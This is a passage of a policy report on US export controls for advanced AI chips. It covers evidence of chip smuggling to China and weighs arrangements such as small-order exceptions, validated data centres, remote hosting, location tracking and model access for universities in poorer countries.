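Defenders of the controls argue that without screening, many chips sold to third countries would end up in China. The evidence that this happens through Southeast Asia has become much stronger. Nanos and colleagues compare Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics and find that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product first, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure.

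This doesn't prove smuggling by itself, since the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is typical of a server full of advanced AI chips and many times the price of an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of the gap between the Chinese and Taiwanese figures could be legal, because BIS has been able to license H200 sales to China since January. But licensed chips have to leave from the United States, so they cannot account for expensive servers that arrive from Malaysia.

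SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in total. At about 1.5 megawatts per thousand H100s, that is enough power for a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The two estimates are roughly consistent, given that SemiAnalysis's covers another year of trade.

Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for allegations that might be wrong, and scaled up the result for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had been detected, with a middle value of 25%, and got a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The detection rate is largely a guess, informed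 by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and is the main reason the range is so wide.

Epoch AI lists twelve cases of suspected chip diversion and describes none of them as passing through Africa. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the list. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, of Singapore, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These are allegations, and some of the missing chips may not have gone to China. But the cases suggest that inspectors would do best to concentrate on very large commercial buyers.

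Donated chips could still be stolen and resold. Chinese buyers have paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and dealers there have handled orders of a few hundred chips, so a thief could sell the example cluster's thousand H100s without much trouble. The defenders are therefore right that somebody should check where the chips are, for example by regularly counting the machines in Nairobi, but the risk of theft does little to justify refusing to send any to Kinshasa.

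Chinese companies have also gained access to Nvidia chips without smuggling them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips they rented in Southeast Asia. Closing that route required the remote access rule, and the new country licences add less to that rule than the scale of Chinese activity in the region might suggest.

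### Do the controls push countries towards China?

CSIS warns that controls aimed at China could spill over onto developing countries and turn them towards Chinese suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment essay accepts the need for controls but argues that Washington has done too little to help American companies sell abroad. It recommends that the United States make its best offer to a few large markets: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. BIS has since imposed licence requirements on two of them, Brazil and Indonesia.

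The warning would come true only if a country couldn't get American chips and China could supply an alternative. Most poor countries can get American chips, because suppliers can ship H100s to them without a destination licence. The early reaction in Southeast Asia doesn't fit the prediction either, since Malaysia told its data centres to follow the American rules and Singapore opened talks. However, a few weeks is too short to settle the question, and governments that publicly comply may still be looking for other suppliers.

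China has also had few chips to spare. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, shipped 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024, and SemiAnalysis expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, mostly the 910C, which on paper is about as powerful as the slower H100. These numbers depended heavily on a stock of more than 2.9 million pieces of processed silicon that TSMC had made for Huawei in violation of export controls, which SemiAnalysis expected to run out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of America's BIS, gave Congress a far lower estimate in June 2025, saying that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Production has probably grown since, but so has Chinese demand.

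Few exports of Huawei's Ascend chips are on record. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of them by 2026, but her ministry withdrew the statement within about a day. That summer, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small quantities to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not closed a deal. None of these countries is among the poorest. Some Chinese sales to governments may have gone unreported, but there is no evidence that a university in Sudan, for example, could order a thousand Ascends instead of Nvidia H100s.

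Even if poorer countries could get Huawei's AI chips, using them could breach American law. In May 2025, BIS said in guidance that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of US export rules, because they were designed or produced with American software or equipment. Under a general prohibition in those rules, anyone who buys, sells, finances or uses an item while knowing about such a breach can be committing one too. BIS first announced that this applied to use anywhere in the world. It soon dropped that phrase, but the legal reasoning also applies outside China.

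BIS would find it hard to enforce this against a Sudanese university with no American business. A donor is more exposed, especially one that banks in the United States or wants to buy Nvidia chips for another project. For the nine least developed countries in D:5, the United States presumes it will deny export licences for its own chips and also warns against using Chinese ones. CSIS is partly right about these countries, although they are more likely to end up with no chips than to turn to China.

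Chinese companies have advantages in price and finance that have little to do with the controls. The Carnegie Endowment essay reports that Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20–40% less than American ones, and that Chinese state banks lend for data centres with few stated conditions. A government with a small budget might choose Huawei for these reasons even if the United States dropped every licence requirement. China can also sell the other parts of a data centre, such as buildings, networks and cooling, without having many advanced chips to put in it.

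Chinese companies have spread their models much more successfully than their chips. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so a university can run them on whatever hardware it has. The Carnegie essay reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, while Meta's Llama 4, an American open-weight model from the same period, supports twelve. The essay acknowledges that the number of languages may be partly marketing, since a model can handle a language badly and still be listed as supporting it.

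For most academic purposes, the choice of model matters more than who makes the chips. A team in Dhaka could run the Chinese model Qwen on Nvidia hardware in Nairobi without breaching any of the export rules on chips. The controls hardly explain the team's choice, because a researcher with plenty of American chips would also prefer a model that is free and works in Bengali. If the US government is worried about Chinese influence over what people read and learn, more open American models would probably help more than looser chip licences. But a government that wants its own data centre needs physical chips, and in Brazil or Indonesia the licence may still affect which suppliers it approaches.

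### Dependence on American companies

The South Centre and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on digital rights and development, have a more basic objection. They think that poorer countries already depend too much on a few foreign technology companies, and that easier licences would not change this. The South Centre's requests for open-source AI and control over national data fit this view.

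The strongest support for this view comes from people who want to sell more American technology. The Carnegie Endowment essay lists several advantages of spreading American cloud services, including that the United States can restrict the computing power as needed and deny adversaries access. It also notes that switching suppliers is expensive once customers have built their systems and trained their staff around one. Governments in poorer countries could see these same points as reasons to be careful.

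In November 2026, buyers in Malaysia and Thailand lost their deliveries within days because of a decision in Washington, even though their orders had been legal when they placed them.

This dependence is hard to avoid. A Chinese supplier would bring its own risks, which CSIS says include surveillance and reliance on Chinese systems and workers. No poor country can build its own advanced chips, and buying from several suppliers is difficult when one company makes most of them. Refusing American chips on principle would leave researchers in Nairobi with less computing power without making them more independent.

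Local ownership reduces the problem but does not remove it. Cassava buys its chips from Nvidia, so it would suffer if the United States extended its licence requirements to South Africa. But the chips already in Cape Town would keep running through a halt in shipments for as long as Cassava could repair them, whereas an American cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes. That is a reason for the consortium to own the example cluster instead of spending the whole donation on cloud credits, even if credits would buy more computing time in the first year.

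## Arrangements that could meet both aims

Owning chips protects a university from losing access if a cloud company closes its account, but universities in Brazil or the Democratic Republic of the Congo need a US licence to get them. Several ways to ease this requirement have already been worked out, some in rules that BIS wrote and later abandoned, others in sanctions law and nuclear diplomacy. The ones BIS could adopt most easily exclude countries in Country Group D:5, where the licence is hardest to get.

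### A small-order exception

A Brazilian university that orders two servers needs the same kind of licence as a company that orders two thousand. The worldwide AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have exempted the university from this requirement. Under its Low Processing Performance exception, BIS would have let each recipient outside D:5 and Macau receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The example cluster would have used 59% of one year's allowance.

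No official would have had to approve the sale, but the recipient, meaning whoever owned the chips, would have had to certify that the order did not take it over the limit, counting purchases from every supplier. The supplier would have sent the certificate to BIS within 30 days, and reported shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

BIS reasoned that such quantities are well below what the most advanced models need. At 40% of peak speed, the annual allowance of 1,700 H100s would take 4.7 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But the allowance reset every January, so a buyer that used all of it for three years would own 5,100 chips and could do the same work in 19 months.

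BIS could add a similar exception to the current rules without waiting for Congress. This would help universities in Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries that BIS added in November 2026, and in places such as Vietnam, Pakistan, Egypt and Laos. Kenya would gain nothing, since chips can already go there without a destination licence.

The exception's weak point is that the certificate is only a signature. A smuggler who registered ten companies could order 17,000 H100s a year, and each company would be telling the truth about its own purchases. BIS tried to limit this by excluding sales through distributors and transfers within a country. Restricting the exception to universities, hospitals and public research institutes would do more, because these are much harder to set up than a trading company, which anyone can set up in a week. BIS should then allow transfers within a country,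 so that universities could accept used chips from cloud companies.

BIS kept its strict rules for D:5 countries because it had concluded that military and intelligence services in "destinations of concern" could use even a few advanced chips. A revived exception with the same wording would exclude these countries again.

### Pre-approved data centres

BIS can also approve a data centre once, as a Data Center Validated End User, and then let suppliers ship to it without a separate licence each time. It created this status in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Data centres are eligible in any country that needs a licence for advanced chips, except those in D:5. A cluster in São Paulo would therefore be a natural candidate, but one in Nairobi would not need the status. The AI Diffusion Rule later split the programme in two. Its repeal has presumably restored the 2024 version,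 though applicants should check the current text of § 748.15.

The applicant must give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and describe any dealings with blacklisted organisations. It must also submit plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and its supply chain, and explain how much computing power each use requires. Once approved, it must report every six months on which chips it has, who uses them and for what, and American officials can visit to check. BIS may also cap the computing power that the data centre provides to certain countries.

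A university cannot meet all of this by itself, because BIS considers whether the host country's government has promised the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. Its rector would need the foreign ministry's help, and the ministry might not want to negotiate with Washington over one campus.

Neither version of the programme includes an estimate of the host's compliance costs. BIS estimates that the submission takes 29.4 minutes, which almost certainly excludes the time needed to write a cybersecurity plan. For a Brazilian public university, staff alone might cost roughly $240,000 to $480,000 a year, assuming twelve people at $20,000 to $40,000 each. Guarding the site and monitoring the network would each need one person on duty at all times. Covering those 168 hours a week takes about five people per post after holidays and sick leave. The other two staff would be a security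 engineer and a compliance officer.

Certification could cost more. The 2024 rule requires compliance with relevant US cybersecurity standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* specifies FedRAMP High for the 2025 version. This is the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, with about 400 controls. American companies commonly spend between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars to meet it. The university's first year might therefore cost $1 million to $3 million in total. That is a tenth or less of the price of a thousand H100s, so a large donor could cover it. But most of these costs are fixed, and for a cluster of 64 chips they could exceed the price of the hardware.

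BIS clearly had bigger customers in mind. Under the 2025 version, the lowest ceiling for a company with "national" approved status was 633 million TPP in one country, equivalent to 40,000 H100s. A lighter status for public hosts under 27 million TPP could keep the inspections but drop the certification and replace lists of individual users with totals for each institution. It would still protect against diversion better than any other arrangement for shipping chips, because someone would regularly count the machines and ask who was using them.

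### Remote access through a trusted host

For researchers in Sudan or Haiti, a host in another country is the most realistic source of computing power at present. The consortium in Nairobi could act as one, with universities vouching for their own staff. It could adapt Egan and Heim's scheme by asking for more information only as an allocation grew. The levels might look like this:

| Allocation | What the university does | What the host does |
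|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 chips for 90 days | Confirms the researcher's name, post and project | Screens the name against sanctions lists |
| Up to 64 chips for a year | Also names a supervisor and the project's funders | Reads the proposal and reviews usage every month |
| More than 64 chips | Also explains what model it will train and who will get the weights | Checks the funders and any owners, and refers the request to a committee |

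Eight H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the European Union's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. Most academic projects would fit in the lowest level. The host could give 94 research groups in D:5 countries eight chips each at the same time and stay just under the 12 million TPP limit on remote access, although a cautious host would stop earlier.

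The host would have to add up the computing used by all of a university's accounts, so that nobody could avoid the fuller checks by splitting a project between them. It would also have to keep its running total for all D:5 institutions.

Checks based on size do little against misuse that needs only a few chips, such as stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model. One precaution is to vary the kind of access as well as the amount. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between renting out the hardware itself, which suits experts, and offering a platform with ready-made tools. A first-time user could start on a platform with a fixed set of models and software, and a university that wanted full control of its eight chips could ask for it. This would stop careless or casual misuse, but a determined researcher with a valid account could probably still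 get round it.

The host could be an existing public computing system. Rich countries have built these for their own researchers, including the American NAIRR, the British AI Research Resource and the European Union's network of supercomputers. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the TPP of an H100. If its owners set aside 1% for universities in D:5 countries, those universities would have about 240 chips, or 3.8 million TPP, without anyone buying or shipping hardware. The owners would have to change their access rules, and German researchers already compete for time on the machine. Still, this would be the quickest way for European governments to provide the computing they pledge.

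Remote access still leaves users dependent on their internet connection, and governments without a data centre of their own.

### A jointly run facility with conditions

A shared facility could belong to all the governments that use it. GovAI, the research centre behind the benefit-sharing report, compares a common pool of computing power to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and use. Applicants would get time on the pool according to agreed criteria, such as where they live and whether their work would benefit low- and middle-income countries. GovAI also suggests that states with advanced AI could make access to such benefits conditional on taking part in international safety agreements.

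For the example cluster, the six governments might agree that nobody may use the chips for military or intelligence work or resell time on them. Anyone planning a training run above 10^23 FLOP, which would take the whole cluster three days, would have to give advance notice, and a run above 10^24 FLOP would need a board vote. An outside inspector would count the machines and read the scheduling logs once a year, and the board could suspend a member after a hearing.

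Joint ownership would not exempt the facility from US rules. If the facility gave institutions in Country Group D:5 countries more than 757 H100s, its supplier would still need a licence under § 744.24. But BIS reviews those applications case by case, and a signed agreement with inspections would give its officials a reason to approve them.

GovAI cites nuclear energy as a precedent. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps its members use nuclear science in medicine, farming and power generation. It also runs safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them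 and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and to help in developing it.

The Congo took part early, and a small American research reactor, the first in Africa, started up in Kinshasa in 1959. Today the United States would probably refuse to supply the Congo with even one H100. Two of the reactor's fuel rods disappeared in the 1970s. Italian police recovered one in 1998 from criminals who were trying to sell it, and nobody has publicly accounted for the other. The loss shows that promises and paperwork do little if the building is not secure.

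India's first nuclear test, in 1974, is a more serious warning. India made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes before modern safeguards existed. Suppliers then tightened their export rules, even for countries that had kept their promises.

The comparison with AI breaks down in several places:

- **What inspectors can see.** Uranium for a power reactor is enriched too little for a bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same H100 can train a model of crop disease in the morning and one that writes malicious software in the afternoon. Counting chips shows that they are still in the building, so an inspector would need the logs as well, and logs reveal the size of a job much better than its purpose.
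- **What can leave the building.** Anyone diverting plutonium has to carry it out. A model's weights are a file, and a researcher can copy them to another continent without removing anything that an inspector would miss.
- **What each side gives up.** Some states that joined the treaty could have built nuclear weapons, so their promise had value. Haiti has no advanced AI programme to renounce, which gives it little to bargain with.
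- **How much is dangerous.** The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A thousand H100s are a tiny part of the world's AI compute and would take eight years to train one model of the size that California regulates.

The last difference favours sharing, because small amounts of computing power are much less dangerous than small amounts of plutonium. Inspections can therefore be lighter, and mistakes do less harm.

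Delay may be the largest practical problem. SESAME, a research facility in Jordan whose members include Iran, Israel and Pakistan, shows that governments on very bad terms can share a scientific machine. But it opened in 2017, about twenty years after scientists proposed it, and US sanctions made it hard for Iran to pay its share. After even a five-year wait for a treaty, chips would be badly out of date. The consortium would do better to start with a contract between universities and let governments join later.

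### Chips that report their location

If suppliers could see where their chips were, they would have less reason to fear that a cluster in Nairobi might end up in Shenzhen. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already tracks chip locations by combining status data from the servers with the time messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

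The timing part relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Nairobi sends a question and gets the chip's answer 2 milliseconds later, the signal can have travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 9,600 kilometres from Nairobi, could not answer in less than 96 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or an ordinary computer in Nairobi could reply in its place.

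A fast answer proves that the chip is near the trusted computer that questioned it, but a slow answer may be due to either distance or a congested connection, so an honest hospital's server might appear to be in another country. Poorer countries also have fewer trusted computers nearby to send the questions from, so the method works worst in some of the places where donors would most like to use it.

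Location checks are imprecise even with good connections. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Kenya from China, but not Kinshasa from Brazzaville, the capital of the neighbouring Republic of the Congo, a few miles away across the river. The difference matters because a chip needs a US licence in Kinshasa but not in Brazzaville.

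On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to combat GPU smuggling. It gave no starting date. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that the hardware is where it should be. A university consortium is probably not a neocloud, but it could volunteer to use the tool, which is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

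Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, called this a significant endorsement. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of passing, but as of 4 December it was not law.

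The draft leaves the method to the Commerce Department, which could choose inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but the rollout of Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easy to believe.

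The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) gives the department up to a year after enactment. It would then apply to covered chips sent to any foreign country, including Kenya. For the example cluster, inspections would be the simplest option. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers in one building, and two people with a barcode reader could count them in a day. Rehman objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which a dishonest owner can prepare for. Random visits would solve this, and an honest university could easily accept them.

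Location checks show where a chip is but not who is logged in to it, so they do not help enforce the limit on remote access. They would be most useful as a condition of another arrangement, such as a small-order exception that BIS would otherwise consider too easy to abuse.

The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the package, may matter more to poorer countries. It would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, to China and "other countries of concern" for at least 18 months. If the final text defines these countries by the D:5 list, Congress will write into law the same unintended result that BIS produced in 2023.

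### American AI packages

The United States also promotes AI exports. Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed in July 2025, told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package includes chips, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health, education or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

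A ministry of health with few technical staff might find such a package more useful than a thousand chips, because someone else would make the parts work together. The US government would also know who built and ran the system. GovAI notes that Trump administration officials have described wider access to American AI as a way to counter rival countries' influence in emerging markets. This gives the programme a political motive that may outlast any particular pledge.

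But the packages are exports that somebody has to pay for, so companies will prefer countries that can repay a loan. The order reserves nothing for the least developed countries. It also requires every package to comply with export controls, so a package for the Congo would still face a presumption of denial. A package for Brazil would avoid the chip licence only if an American company owned the machines.

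A donor could still use the programme, for instance by paying for a consortium's package on condition that a fixed share of the computing time goes to public universities in neighbouring countries.

### A standing licence for universities and aid bodies in D:5 countries

The general licence, a tool from sanctions law, could help where chip rules are strictest. The US Treasury issues these licences to let anyone who meets the stated conditions do, without applying, something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. In December 2022, after the UN Security Council adopted a humanitarian exception to its own asset freezes, the Treasury added general licences to many of its sanctions programmes. They cover the official work of UN bodies and certain activities of non-governmental organisations, including education and non-commercial development projects.

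BIS could do the same for chips. It would call the result a licence exception, and the terms might be:

- The recipient is a public or accredited university, a hospital, a UN agency or an established aid organisation.
- The country is in D:5 but not among the eight places whose remote users BIS singled out in January 2026.
- Each recipient may hold up to eight servers, or 64 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 1 million.
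- The recipient does no military, police or intelligence work on them, reports a loss within days, and allows somebody to count them every year.

Local machines can keep working when the internet is down. A UN agency mapping flood damage in Port-au-Prince, for example, may need to process satellite images during an outage. The agency currently needs a licence for the chips, even if its headquarters are in Geneva. A hospital may also want local machines so that it can keep patients' scans in its own building.

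Theft is the main danger, since 64 H100s might sell for $3 million or more on the Chinese black market and a militia could seize them within hours. The loss would be serious for the hospital but would add almost nothing to the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken to China. BIS could reduce the risk by requiring the donor to keep legal ownership and to remove the machines if fighting came close. In much of Sudan no sensible donor would install them at all, and universities there would do better with computing accounts in Nairobi.

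Legal permission might not be enough to bring in suppliers. Banks have often refused to handle payments to countries such as Syria and Sudan even when a general licence allowed them, and a chip dealer might react the same way. It would help if BIS published a short list of approved recipients, so that the dealer only had to look up a name.

### Access to models instead of chips

Many people who ask for computing power want it to get an answer, a translation or a working program. A donor could instead pay for accounts with an AI company, or for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a university's own software send requests to a model. The company runs the chips, so the donor ships no hardware and the user needs no training in machine learning.

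US rules have placed few restrictions on access to AI through applications and APIs. Even the AI Diffusion Rule added no new ones, and BIS presented this access as a way for people everywhere to benefit while the most powerful models stayed in secure locations. The rule also left open-weight models uncontrolled.

The companies have their own lists of countries where their models are unavailable. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* reports that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus. Of the nine least developed countries in D:5, only Myanmar was on any of the three lists. A clinic in Goma or a school in Port-au-Prince could therefore use the leading American models at a time when shipping a chip to either would have required a licence. These lists are nearly two years old and may have changed, so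 a donor should check the current ones.

A company that hosts its own AI model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A lender of chips doesn't have this control over what users run, and neither does the developer of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

Model access would not meet all the needs of the plant scientist from Khartoum. She could ask a general model about sorghum disease or have it write her training code, but she would still need the eight chips to build and own a recogniser trained on her own photographs. A team working on Lingala would have a similar problem if the commercial models handled the language badly, because it could not retrain them itself. Hospitals might also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send patients' records to a company abroad. Still, model access would serve far more people than any cluster,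 most of them not researchers, so a donor with a limited budget might sensibly spend part of it on each.

### Do conditions keep recipients dependent?

Almost all of these arrangements let the supplier or its government cut off access. BIS can revise or revoke a data centre's approval, a host can close accounts, and an AI company can withdraw from a country. Critics argue that conditional access makes dependence permanent. A university that has trained its staff and planned its research around a foreign system will find it hard to refuse new conditions.

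GovAI warns that states with advanced AI could break their promises and leave recipients more vulnerable than before. It also warns that terms such as a ban on building competing models, or a requirement to use one company's cloud, could prevent a country from developing its own abilities. It cites a precedent from climate policy, where technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol often came with intellectual-property clauses that made it difficult for recipients to adapt the technology.

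The strength of the objection depends on what the recipient would have otherwise. A university in Kinshasa would probably be refused a licence now, so 64 chips with an annual inspection would leave it better off, even if the licence later lapsed. A Kenyan university can import chips anyway, so it would give up some freedom and gain nothing by agreeing to foreign inspections and reports to Washington. Donors should therefore not apply one set of conditions to the whole cluster merely because three of the six countries are in D:5. The consortium can limit the extra reporting to the chips those three countries use.

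A condition that bans military use restricts what people do with the machines, while one that demands support for the donor's position at the UN would use them to pressure the recipient. GovAI thinks commitment and accountability mechanisms will probably be necessary. For the example cluster, these could include a fixed term of five years, six months' notice before any withdrawal, a hearing before any suspension, and a right for researchers to keep their data and the models they have trained. Local staff should run the machines from the start, because their skills would remain if the donor left.

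None of this would bind the US government, so researchers should also keep copies of their work outside the cluster.

### The arrangements applied to the example cluster

The table assumes 1,000 H100s under local public ownership, unless it says otherwise. "Congo" means the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Arrangement | Chip licence | Remote access limit (12 million TPP for D:5 users) | Identity checks | Training thresholds |
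|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Brazil: no longer needed. Congo: excluded. Kenya: not needed anyway | Still applies | Owner certifies its purchases; nothing changes for users | No change |
| Pre-approved data centre | Brazil: one approval covers later shipments. Congo: excluded. Kenya: not eligible and not needed | Still applies; BIS can set a stricter limit | Customer list and half-yearly reports to BIS | No change, though the reports might reveal a very large run |
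| Trusted host in Kenya | Not needed | Met if the host keeps D:5 users to about 700 chips | Universities vouch for small users; full checks above 64 chips | The smallest accounts stay below 10^23 FLOP |
| Joint facility with conditions | Same as for any other owner in that country | Licence needed above 757 chips; inspections would support the application | Members vouch for users and exclude military work | Board votes on runs above 10^24 FLOP |
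| Location reporting | Does not replace a licence, but could be a condition of one | No help | No help | No effect |
| American AI package | Brazil: not needed if a US company owns the chips. Congo: presumption of denial | Still applies | The operator's own checks | No change |
| Standing licence for D:5 | Congo: up to 64 chips per recipient without applying | 64 chips are far below it | Supplier looks up the recipient on a list | 64 chips would take 12.5 years to reach 10^25 FLOP |
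| Model access | No chips move | Probably does not apply to ordinary users, but BIS has not said so | The AI company's account rules | Duties stay with the model's developer |
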